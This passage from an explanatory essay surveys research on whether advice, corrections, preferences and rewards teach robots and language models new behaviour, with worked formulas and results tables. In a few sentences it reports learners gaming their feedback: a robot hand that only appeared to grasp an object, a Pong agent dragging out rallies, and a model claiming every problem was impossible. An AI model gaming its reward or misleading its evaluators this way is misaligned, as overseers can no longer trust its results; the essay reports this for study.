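
with ζ at least zero and as large as possible, and the same again for east. With these constraints, the learner arrived at a sensible reward function, although the advice covered less than a tenth of the grid. None of the direction in its behaviour can have come from the demonstrations.

This is the least general form of advice, however. A person would say "keep to the diagonal" once, but the method needed the same statement nine times because it included no concept of a diagonal, although "north-east" was one of its three actions.

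### Telling a robot which skill to use

The instruction "Slide the card to the edge of the table" could produce a new behaviour in two ways. If the robot can already slide objects, this one sentence may be enough to make it apply that skill to a card. If it has never slid anything, the sentence describes the goal, but something else has to produce the motion, and advice has to help the robot build the skill.

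Most spoken correction of robots has been of the first kind. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) is an influential example. In its system, a high-level policy chooses a verbal instruction based on the scene, and a low-level policy turns that instruction into arm movements. If the robot is about to miss a bag's opening, a person might say "move left a little". The spoken phrase replaces the high-level policy's choice, and the arm responds at once. The system also saves the correction and later retrains the high-level policy on it, so that the policy is more likely to choose the same instruction in similar situations.

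This retraining taught the two-armed robot when to use its skills and raised its success rate across three long tasks by 20% over the base policy, with spoken corrections as the only extra supervision. But even with a person correcting it live, the robot failed often, and did only slightly better than it did alone after retraining. The person's choice of instructions was close to ideal, so most of the remaining failures must have come from the low-level policy, which could not carry out the instructions well enough.

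Since then, several groups have given the high-level role to a general vision-language model, which picks instructions for a vision-language-action model to carry out. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found that such models often choose reasonable instructions that have the wrong effect. In one task, a robot arm had to put a hammer on a plate and then pick up a mushroom. When the instruction mentioned the hammer, the arm grasped a spoon, probably because hammers were rare or absent in its training data. Instructions such as "move right" got it to the hammer. In another task, the word "drop" made the arm let go of a piece of sushi before it reached the bowl.

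The researchers' remedy was to have the robot learn from experience what each instruction does. A vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes up to 100 instructions. The robot tries them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates how useful each one is in each situation. The algorithm changes only the instructions the arm's policy receives, not the policy itself. On some tasks, the success rate rose from near 0% to as much as 80% after 60 to 100 attempts. For each real-robot task, the researchers also supplied three successful runs, which an operator produced by giving the arm instructions one at a time.

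Two other reinforcement learning methods, which adjusted the arm's movements while keeping the original instruction fixed, made no progress on several of these tasks. With that instruction, the arm almost never did anything close to the right thing, so there was little to improve. Other instructions led to movements that the original would not have produced in any practical number of attempts. An engineer who tests a policy with a single instruction may therefore conclude that it lacks a behaviour that a different instruction would produce.

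The finished behaviours combined existing skills in new ways. Bhatia and colleagues chose tasks whose individual steps were well represented in the training data, and they say the method requires a policy that responds differently to different instructions. Even so, every method they tried failed on the same four of their ten simulated tasks.

### Critiques that a language model learns to do without

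A robot that needs someone to say "move left a little" every time hasn't learned much. Similarly, a language model may correct a wrong answer after being given criticism, then make the same mistake when the next user asks.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can keep the benefit of criticism after the criticism stops. During training, the model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the model tries again with the comments in view. In the final test, the model gets only the question and one attempt. Rewarding good answers in both rounds mostly improved the second answer, because nothing in that procedure made the model apply what it had read to later first attempts.

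Song and colleagues' first method, self-distillation, trains the model to produce its good revised answers from the question alone, without the critic's comments. It weights each revision by its score minus the average score of the first attempts. If the model makes four attempts at a puzzle and gets one right, the average is 0.25. If the critic's comments then lead to four correct revisions, each gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average score of the revisions themselves, which is more usual, would give each a weight of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the critic's most helpful comments.

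There is a further choice here that bears on whether the model can acquire new answers. The revisions come from a model that has read the comments, and a strict statistical correction would multiply each one's weight by

(probability of the answer without the comments) / (probability of the answer with them)

This factor is 0.001 for an answer that the comments made a thousand times more likely. Song and colleagues left it out because it made training unstable. As a result, the most novel answers, which the model would hardly ever have reached alone, keep their full weight.

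The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critic's comments on its answers, alongside ordinary training on scores. This helps most when success is rare. A model that solves one puzzle in a thousand rarely produces a success to learn from, but every failed attempt comes with a comment explaining what went wrong. A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers when no critic is available, although the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

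The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and the critic was a far larger model with 235 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems the learner solved on its first attempt, without comments. In "scores with comments", the learner received comments during training but learned only from scores.

| Task | Before training | Scores alone | Scores with comments | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
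|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains over scores alone are very large on the puzzles and small in mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the test problems closely resembled the training problems for the puzzles but not for mathematics. In a story-writing test marked out of ten, self-distillation reached 8.80, against 6.83 for scores alone.

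Self-distillation did worse on both tasks where the researchers replaced the comments with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. They also describe cases in which the model claimed that every problem was impossible, and comments stopped it from doing so.

The critic was much larger than the learner, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge the learner lacked. That would fit the view that feedback itself contains the new behaviour, just as the iCub's teacher knew how to hold a cylinder. But the learner wrote every revised answer itself, so it must already have been able to act on the comments. The comments brought out an ability that training then made permanent, so the model went further than a robot that waits for its next instruction.

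### Learning what the words mean

In all these systems, the learner starts with some connection between the teacher's words and the world. Engineers defined "near" for the grid game, robots learned their commands from labelled recordings, and a language model has read billions of sentences before anyone criticises it. A critic of the view that advice adds new behaviour can argue that the behaviour comes mostly from this connection. The hammer case supports this argument, since a clear word sent the arm to a spoon.

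A partial reply is that a learner can sometimes work out what words mean from the corrections themselves. In *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2019) built a simulated agent that had to stack ten coloured blocks into a tower without knowing the colour rules the tower had to obey. The agent could read each block's colour as red, green and blue values, but it knew no colour words and did not know which shades belonged together.

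Whenever the agent made a move that broke a rule or made the tower impossible to finish, a simulated teacher pointed at the problem and objected, for example by saying "No, put red blocks on blue blocks". This sentence can mean either that every red block must sit on a blue one or that every blue block must have a red one on top of it.

The agent could learn from a correction because it implies that the corrected move broke a rule. Suppose the teacher points at the top two blocks of the tower. If the rule is about where red blocks go, the upper block must be red and the lower one can't be blue. If it is about what goes on blue blocks, the lower block must be blue and the upper one can't be red. An agent that suspects the upper block is red can therefore conclude that the rule is probably about red blocks and that the lower block is probably not blue. It stores the upper block's colour values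 as a likely example of "red", weighted by its confidence, which helps it interpret both the word and the rule when it next encounters a similar shade. A planning program then uses the inferred rules to build towers from blocks the teacher has never commented on.

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with one that used only the teacher's "no" and pointing and ignored the other words. They tested both agents on four sets of rules, with 50 towers to build under each, and counted the corrected moves. The agent that used language made fewer mistakes on all four sets and ended up almost perfect on most of them. The other agent became almost perfect only when there was a single rule, and even then it had learned 25 narrow rules about particular shades, while the agent that used language had learned the one rule the teacher meant.

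The agent's advantage depended on how many words it had to learn. It learned much faster than its rival when three rules all mentioned red and it needed only four colour words, but it struggled and did only a little better when three rules used six different colours. Learning the colours was the slowest part of the process, so a sentence that covers many situations saves effort only once the learner knows what its words mean.

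The agent also had a lot of help. It knew in advance that there were rules, what form they took and that the unknown words named colours. The teacher never made a mistake and followed a fixed policy for when to object, which the agent knew. Placing one block on another was a built-in action. Appelgren and Lascarides used colour as a stand-in for properties such as "heavy" and "fragile", which matter when packing boxes. Their agent could learn "maroon" because it could already measure the difference between maroon and other shades. If the teacher had said "put heavy blocks at the bottom", no number of corrections would have taught the agent what "heavy" meant, because it could not sense weight.

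## The case that scores and preferences lead learners to behaviour nobody showed

Corrections and advice both depend on a teacher who knows roughly what the learner should do differently, and often nobody does. A person watching a simulated one-legged robot can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but probably can't work out which motor should push harder at which moment. Demonstrating the flip is no easier, because a person's body is shaped differently from the robot's.

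Recognising a behaviour is often easier than performing it, so a teacher can score or compare attempts and leave the learner to find the behaviour by trial and error. Training makes the better attempts more likely, and the next attempts vary around those. After enough rounds, the learner may do something nobody demonstrated, provided that some attempts are better than others and the teacher's judgements reflect the difference.

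### A model that stands in for the teacher

Trial and error can take many hours of practice, and nobody can watch it all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to a person's choices and used it to score the learner's attempts in the person's place.

The learner practises in a simulator, and the software cuts its attempts into clips one or two seconds long. From time to time, a person watches two clips and picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that gives a score to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total R is the sum of those scores. The model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

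P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred.

Suppose the person picks B. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, −log 0.27, or about 1.3. If the person had picked A, the loss would have been 0.3. To reduce the loss, an optimiser changes the network so that moments like those in B score higher and moments like those in A score lower.

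Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. The policy produces new clips, the person compares some of them, and the software refits the reward model to all the choices so far. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and showed the person the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

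The person has to keep comparing new clips as the learner changes. When the researchers collected choices only at the start of training, the learner sometimes found behaviour that scored well but nobody wanted. In the table-tennis video game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies were extremely long. Early in training there were probably no such rallies for anyone to reject.

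### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The best-known product of this loop is a backflip that Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned without any demonstrations. The robot started by acting randomly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, it could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. By then it had practised for about 70 hours in simulation.

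The feedback held far too little information to specify the motion. Nine hundred choices between two clips convey at most about 900 bits, enough to store 28 motor commands as ordinary 32-bit numbers, and Hopper needs three commands at every step of the simulation. The comparisons could therefore only guide the search, and the learner had to work out the details through practice.

The person also didn't have to wait for the robot to do a backflip before giving feedback, because ranking two failures can guide a learner towards something it has never done. A robot moving at random falls over in many ways, and someone comparing two falls can prefer the one that tips further backwards. Once the robot tips backwards reliably, the person can start to favour height, then rotation, then a clean landing.

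In the racing game Enduro, a learner driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. People comparing clips tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and a policy trained on their choices outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the game's score.

The backflip is a favourable case in some respects. The researchers, who knew how the system worked, gave the feedback themselves. For comparison, they spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The method did worse when clips were hard to judge. With human feedback, it never got past the first level of the game Q\*bert, perhaps because a second or two of play is confusing to watch. A learner can also exploit what the teacher fails to see, as when one robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

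Even so, the backflip shows that preferences can produce a behaviour nobody demonstrated. But Hopper started with random movement, so the result doesn't show what preferences would do to a policy trained by imitation, which starts with a narrow range of movements that mostly work.

### Going beyond the best demonstration

If a teacher ranks several poor demonstrations from worst to best, a learner may also be able to work out what makes one better than another and use that to outperform them all. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this, called T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

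T-REX fits a reward model to pairs of excerpts from the ranked demonstrations, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the model's scores, with no further feedback. The method uses only what the demonstrator's screen showed, not the button presses, so the policy never copies an action.

Suppose a teacher ranks three recordings of a robot carrying a full cup to a shelf. The robot lurches less in each higher-ranked recording, but it still lurches slightly in the best one. A reward model that gives higher scores to gentler motion will fit this ranking, and it will give its highest scores to a carry with no lurch, which no recording shows. But suppose the carries also took four, six and eight seconds, from worst to best. A model that rewards slowness would fit the ranking equally well, and a policy trained on it might move so slowly that the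 cup never reaches the shelf.

T-REX therefore assumes that what separates bad demonstrations from mediocre ones would also separate mediocre ones from excellent ones. Brown and colleagues tested it on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from game-playing programs early in their training. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward model. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX and with a policy that imitated the same demonstrations.

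| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The researchers checked the assumption directly by applying the reward models to games played far better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predicted scores kept rising with the real ones. In Pong, the model gave higher rewards to long games in which neither side won or lost by much. Predictions were also poor in Hero, where the policy scored nothing.

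In Q\*bert, the policy got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The reward model tracked the real score badly in this game, so the learner can't have found the trick mainly by extrapolating correctly from the ranking. It seems to have come across it while optimising a rather inaccurate reward. This gain, the largest in the table, is therefore good evidence that search can find new behaviour, but only weak evidence that learners can extrapolate from rankings.

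The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, the method tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their choices matched the true order only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

### Pushing a can that every demonstration grasped

A more direct test would train a policy on demonstrations that all use the same strategy, then give it feedback that doesn't describe any other. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *SimpleVLA-RL* with OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that first learned from demonstrations and then practised in simulation. Each attempt earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not, regardless of the method used.

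For each starting scene, the policy makes eight attempts. The software then compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The software discards those groups and collects others until it has enough with mixed results.

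The method therefore needs varied attempts. The official version of OpenVLA-OFT outputs a single fixed action in each situation, so Li and colleagues modified it to output probabilities over 256 discrete values. They also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely options, from 1.0 to 1.6. If the policy is choosing between two actions and gives one a 1% probability at a temperature of 1.0, raising the temperature to 1.6 increases that probability to about 5.4%. The chance of a new manoeuvre that needs three such choices in a row then rises from one in a million to about one in 6,500.

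Many similar training methods add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Li and colleagues left it out, partly because it might discourage new behaviour, but in their tests removing it improved results only slightly. They gained more from the higher temperature, from discarding uniform groups, and from loosening the limit on how fast an unlikely action can become more likely. Each of these improved success on LIBERO's longest tasks by about 10% to 15%.

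With one demonstration per task, the policy succeeded on average 48.9% of the time across four groups of LIBERO tasks. Practice raised that average to 96.9%, compared with 91.0% for a policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task without practice. On the longest tasks, the success rate rose from 17.3% to 91.7% after practice.

These gains are large, but they are not strong evidence of new behaviour. One demonstration already shows a complete way to do the task, and the policy could repeat it successfully about half the time. Practice mostly made the policy reliable from other starting positions.

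The more surprising result came from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to move a can to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After training with rewards, the policy pushed the can across the table to the pot instead. Success on this task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. The policy also learned to push in tasks where it had to place one object to the left or right of another.

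Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut. They attribute it to the simple reward. Pushing and grasping both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour the demonstrated method. A reward for following the demonstrated steps would have discouraged the push.

### Where the push may have come from

The demonstrations of the can task didn't include pushing, and a reward of 0 or 1 can't describe it. The remaining possible sources of the pushing are the model's earlier training and its own random variation.

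OpenVLA-OFT builds on OpenVLA, a model trained on recordings from many robots. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that the Language Table dataset makes up 4.4% of that training mixture. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes the dataset as recordings of a robot arm moving plastic blocks around a table. According to *GROOT-2* (2024), the arm has a cylindrical tip and moves only in a flat plane. Such an arm can't pick up the blocks, so it has to push them. The model had therefore very probably trained on many examples of pushing before it trained on any demonstration with a can.

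However, those examples were not enough to make it push cans to pots. When Li and colleagues ran the pretrained model without demonstrations of the task, it never succeeded or did anything relevant. Earlier training may have made pushing motions somewhat more likely, but it did not teach the model a usable skill on this robot.

Random variation could explain the rest of the behaviour, or possibly all of it. Suppose the gripper closes too early and knocks the can towards the pot. If the can ends up in the right place, the attempt earns a reward of 1, and training makes all its actions more likely, including the clumsy ones. Later attempts include more knocks, and those that move the can straight to the pot earn the reward most often, so over many rounds knocking the can could become a regular strategy.

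The task's demonstrations contained one strategy, and after success-or-failure feedback the policy used another, pushing. Li and colleagues don't report how often the policy pushed before reward training, so it is still an open question whether pushing was already among the behaviours the policy could realistically produce. Someone who believes that feedback only reweights existing behaviour can argue that the policy already pushed occasionally.

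### Faster than any human operator

A result from a real robot supports the view that practice can produce strategies absent from the demonstrations. At Physical Intelligence, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (*RL Token*, 2026) trained a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable. A person judged each attempt a success or a failure.

The robot started with a large model that had learned the task from human operators and could already do it fairly reliably. It tended to hesitate at the socket, however, touching it, backing away and trying again. Xu and colleagues froze this model and trained a much smaller network to edit its proposed movements. The small network learns to choose movements a that maximise

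Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the situation, ã is the large model's proposal and Q is a learned estimate of future reward. The second term penalises large edits, and β sets how heavily. Since a success is worth slightly less the later it comes, the robot also has a reason to be quick.

After training, the robot usually inserted the plug in one fluid motion. If the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly until it went in. Xu and colleagues report that this wiggle did not appear in the demonstrations. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than the human operators' fastest.

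People could take control during training, and the robot also learned from those takeovers, so they could also have contributed to the improvement. But when the researchers trained the large model to imitate the same takeovers, it was much slower than the robot trained with rewards, though it succeeded about as often. The speed therefore probably didn't come from the takeovers, but one of them could still have included a wiggle.

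The new strategy also stayed close to the old one. The large model already brought the plug to the socket and made small adjustments there, and reward training turned these into a press and a wiggle. Removing the penalty on large edits hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. Each decision consists of 140 numbers, and a robot with only a few hours to practise can't search all their combinations. Li and colleagues did not need such a penalty in simulation, where much more practice is possible.

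### When no attempt succeeds

Rewards for success can't help a learner that never succeeds. Li and colleagues showed this on five RoboTwin tasks by varying the number of demonstrations before reward training. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate before and after reward training.

| Demonstrations per task | Average of five tasks | Moving a can to a pot | Picking up two bottles |
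|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% → 25.4% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 1.2% → 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% → 50.4% | 28.1% → 61.2% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

Without demonstrations, every attempt failed and earned the same reward, so training had no differences in reward to learn from. A policy that succeeds 1.2% of the time has much the same problem. If that rate held during practice, only about 9% of its groups of eight attempts would include a success, compared with about 93% at a success rate of 28%.

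Li and colleagues conclude that gains are negligible when the initial success rate is below 5%. The results for tasks that started at 0% are convincing, but the 5% threshold has little evidence behind it, since only the two-bottle task started between 0% and 5%. Other learners have improved from lower starting points using only scores. The PEAR robot controller started at 1.6%, and the language model that Song and colleagues trained started at 0.1% on one kind of puzzle. The number of attempts a learner can make probably matters as much as its initial success rate.

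Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained robot models with rewards in simulation and then tested them on a real robot. A model that had learned only from real-world demonstrations made almost no progress in the simulator, even after more than three million steps. The same training worked well when models first learned from simulated demonstrations as well, raising average real-world success across four tasks from 40.0% to 64.0% for one model and from 45.9% to 66.1% for another.

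One of the models could not open a drawer on the real robot before reward training, and succeeded 35% of the time afterwards. It practised in simulation, where it may already have opened the drawer sometimes, so it may not have learned the behaviour from zero.

But a learner with no successes doesn't necessarily need demonstrations. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms without any. They varied where each attempt began. Some attempts started with the arm away from the object, some with the arm touching or holding it, and some with the task almost finished, such as with a peg partway into its hole.

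From there, even a clumsy movement sometimes pushes the peg in. The learner discovers that a half-inserted peg is a good position, so it can aim for that when it is holding the peg just above the hole. In this way it learns to succeed from earlier and earlier positions, until it can start with the peg lying on the table.

The arms developed strategies that nobody had specified. To put a drawer into a cabinet, one arm flipped the drawer over and pushed it in without ever gripping it firmly. To attach a table leg, an arm picked up the leg, pressed it against the table to get a better grip and then twisted it into its hole.

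Yin and colleagues rewarded the learner not only for success but also for moving the object closer to the goal and for keeping the gripper near the object. These added rewards can distinguish one failure from another, as a person's preference between two bad backflips does. The starting positions also required a simulator, because software can place a peg halfway into a hole thousands of times, while someone running a real robot would have to do it by hand.

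The rule that a learner can't improve from 0% therefore applies only when every attempt starts at the beginning of the task and earns either 1 or 0. Preferences, partial rewards and easier starting positions can each let the learner improve before it first completes the whole task.

Search may also find less variety than these examples suggest. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, found that standard reinforcement learning with a reward for success tends to settle on a single strategy for each task, even when several would work. If a robot discovers that it can push a can to a pot, further training may make it push every time. It could then lose the grasp it learned from its demonstrations, which it would need if someone put the pot on a shelf.

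## The case that feedback only selects among what the learner already does

A score doesn't show the robot how to move, so if a robot moves differently after a week of scoring, the new movements must have come from somewhere else. On the most sceptical view, the base policy was already producing them, and observers hadn't watched it long enough to see them.

A 2007 robot experiment shows how much selection can achieve by itself, and a short mathematical argument shows its limit.

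### Marking the bad parts of a run

The year before they published their work on advice-operators, Argall, Browning and Veloso described a simpler method, which they later named binary critiquing, in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007). A teacher demonstrates a task, watches the robot attempt it, and marks the stretches that went badly, without indicating what was wrong or what the robot should have done.

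At each moment, the robot found the recorded situation most like its current one and repeated the action the teacher had taken there. Marking a stretch of the robot's behaviour changed which recordings it used. The software traced each action in the stretch to the recording that supplied it, and from then on treated that recording as a worse match than it really was.

Suppose the robot's situation is 2 units from a recording in which the teacher drove straight on and 3 units from one in which the teacher turned left, so the robot drives straight on. If the teacher marks this as bad and the software doubles the first recording's distance to 4, the robot will turn left next time.

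No step in this procedure can add an action to the data. Even so, a simulated robot that had to intercept a ball became more successful and efficient, and Argall and colleagues report that it surpassed its teacher on both measures.

A learner can outperform its teacher in this way because demonstrations vary in quality. Someone steering a robot towards a ball will sometimes turn too late, and a robot that imitates everything will copy the late turns along with the good ones. If the teacher marks the late turns as bad, the robot stops using them. Argall and colleagues argue that the method also suits human teachers, because people are better at judging a performance than at judging what an algorithm should change.

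The robot could also follow whole paths that no demonstration contained, by switching between recordings at any moment. But each action came from the teacher's driving. If the ball had required a sharper turn than the teacher ever made, marking every attempt as bad would only have made the robot try one unsuitable recording after another.

### What the best possible training would produce

Most modern policies assign probabilities to possible behaviours rather than looking up recordings, and reward training shifts those probabilities. Many training methods also include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the base policy. For these methods, we can calculate the best result of training exactly.

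Let y be a behaviour, meaning a whole answer or a whole attempt at a task. In a given situation, the base policy produces y with probability π₀(y), the new policy produces it with probability π(y), and it earns a reward r(y). The aim of training is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the behaviours that the new policy produces, and β sets the price of change. If training has made a behaviour 100 times more likely, each appearance of it costs β × log 100, or about 4.6β.

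Now suppose that training has found the best policy. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one behaviour to another can't improve the total, or there would be a better policy. So a little extra probability must be worth the same on every behaviour. Its worth on behaviour y is

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β

The last β is the same for every behaviour, so it makes no difference to the comparison. The rest must equal some constant c:

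r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = c

Rearranging this gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formal version of this derivation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a shorter proof, which shows that the quantity being maximised is a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. That divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy does as well.

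Under the best policy, each behaviour's probability is therefore its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too, however high the reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The base policy is the prior, the factor exp(r(y) / β) is the evidence, and the new policy is the posterior. A prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence, so rewards can't produce a behaviour to which the base policy gives no probability.

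In one example, the reward for a sentence is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. With β at 1, a sentence with a 50% chance of being inoffensive gets a factor of 0.5, and one that is certain to be inoffensive gets a factor of 1. Training therefore halves the first sentence's probability relative to the second's.

Control theorists already knew of this equivalence. Korbak and his co-authors used it to explain why language models need the penalty, which preserves much of the model's old variety. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring output, even if the scores match human preferences perfectly. They also note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that reproduces the posterior, in which case training can only approximate it.

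### A rare behaviour and a very rare one

Selection can still change a policy greatly. Suppose carrying a full cup smoothly earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for a smooth carry is then exp(10), or about 22,000.

If the base policy carries the cup smoothly in 0.1% of attempts, smooth carries get a weight of 0.001 × 22,000 = 22 under the formula, and all other attempts get 0.999. Smooth carries then make up 22 / 22.999, or about 96%, of attempts. If they start at one in a billion, their weight is only 0.000022, and they end at about 0.002%.

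The table gives the results for several starting probabilities, along with the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in 64 attempts.

| Starting probability | After the best possible training | Seen at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 6% |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 0.006% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% | 0.000006% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

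Someone who watched ten attempts before training and ten afterwards would probably see no smooth carries in the first ten and smooth carries in nearly all of the second ten, even though training had only multiplied a probability that was already above zero.

The change can also be sudden. Li and Liu show that a rare behaviour overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. For a behaviour that starts at one in a billion, that logarithm is about 20.7. With a reward advantage of 1 and a β of 0.1, the quotient is only 10, and the behaviour's final share is 0.002%. Lowering β to 0.04 raises the quotient to 25 and the final share to almost 99%.

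So the formula alone doesn't rule out learning a one-in-a-billion behaviour. But it describes the best policy, which an algorithm has to find by making attempts. The simulated SimpleVLA-RL robots learned nothing from rewards when all their attempts failed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out the same limit in REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most current methods. The limit holds with or without a KL penalty.

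If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a learner starts out producing a smooth carry in 0.1% of attempts, roughly one in 16 batches of 64 attempts would contain one. At a starting rate of one in a billion, only about one batch in 16 million would.

The same arithmetic shows that a behaviour can be absent from thousands of attempts and still become the usual one through selection. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700. At a β of 0.1, selection would raise a behaviour that started at that rate to 89%.

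### Throwing away the failures

An engineer can get much the same result without training by filtering, which means running the base policy repeatedly and keeping only the successes. Wu and colleagues show that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula approaches exactly this result as β shrinks towards zero. With a good scorer and enough attempts, the engineer could use the base policy to produce anything the ideal trained policy does.

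This is probably the best argument for the selection view. If every success earns a reward of 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every success by the same factor, so a policy whose successes are nine-tenths grasps and one-tenth pushes should keep that ratio after training. The formula doesn't apply to the robot in the SimpleVLA-RL study, which was trained without a KL penalty. That robot went from grasping a can to pushing it, which doesn't fit the prediction unless pushes already made up most of its successes.

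Selection can make a policy more varied. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a policy makes the wrong choice 90% of the time and the right one 10%. Weighting the right choice by a factor of 9 makes the two equally common.

Filtering needs more attempts when the base policy gives less probability to good behaviour. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this probability coverage, and prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when sampling several answers and keeping the best. They also found that coverage can get worse during imitation training while the usual measure of imitation error improves. That measure is an average over all the data, so it can hide the loss of a few rare but valuable behaviours.

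### Almost nothing has a probability of zero

The main objection to this argument is that modern networks rarely give anything a probability of zero. To calculate the probability of each possible next word, a language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every word has some chance of coming next, and every text of finite length has some chance of being produced.

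A language model might type out a proof of any theorem by luck. If that counts as already being able to prove the theorem, then it is true that feedback can only select among things the model can already do, but this is of no use to an engineer.

Some robot policies are exceptions because they give some actions a probability of exactly zero. Argall's ball-catching robot could only repeat recorded actions, and some current policies output a single fixed action in each situation. But the objection is correct for most language models and many robots.

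Li and Liu accept it and replace the strict notion with a practical one. They define accessible support as the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They use "capability elicitation" for training that makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and "capability creation" for training that brings new behaviours into it.

Accessible support, the set of behaviours a learner produces often enough for feedback to reinforce, depends on how many attempts the learner can make as well as on its policy. A real robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day would need about 2,700 years to make a billion, while a simulator that runs a million attempts an hour would need about six weeks. A behaviour that appears once in a billion attempts is therefore out of reach for the robot but feasible in the simulator.

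Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, according to how a behaviour relates to this set.

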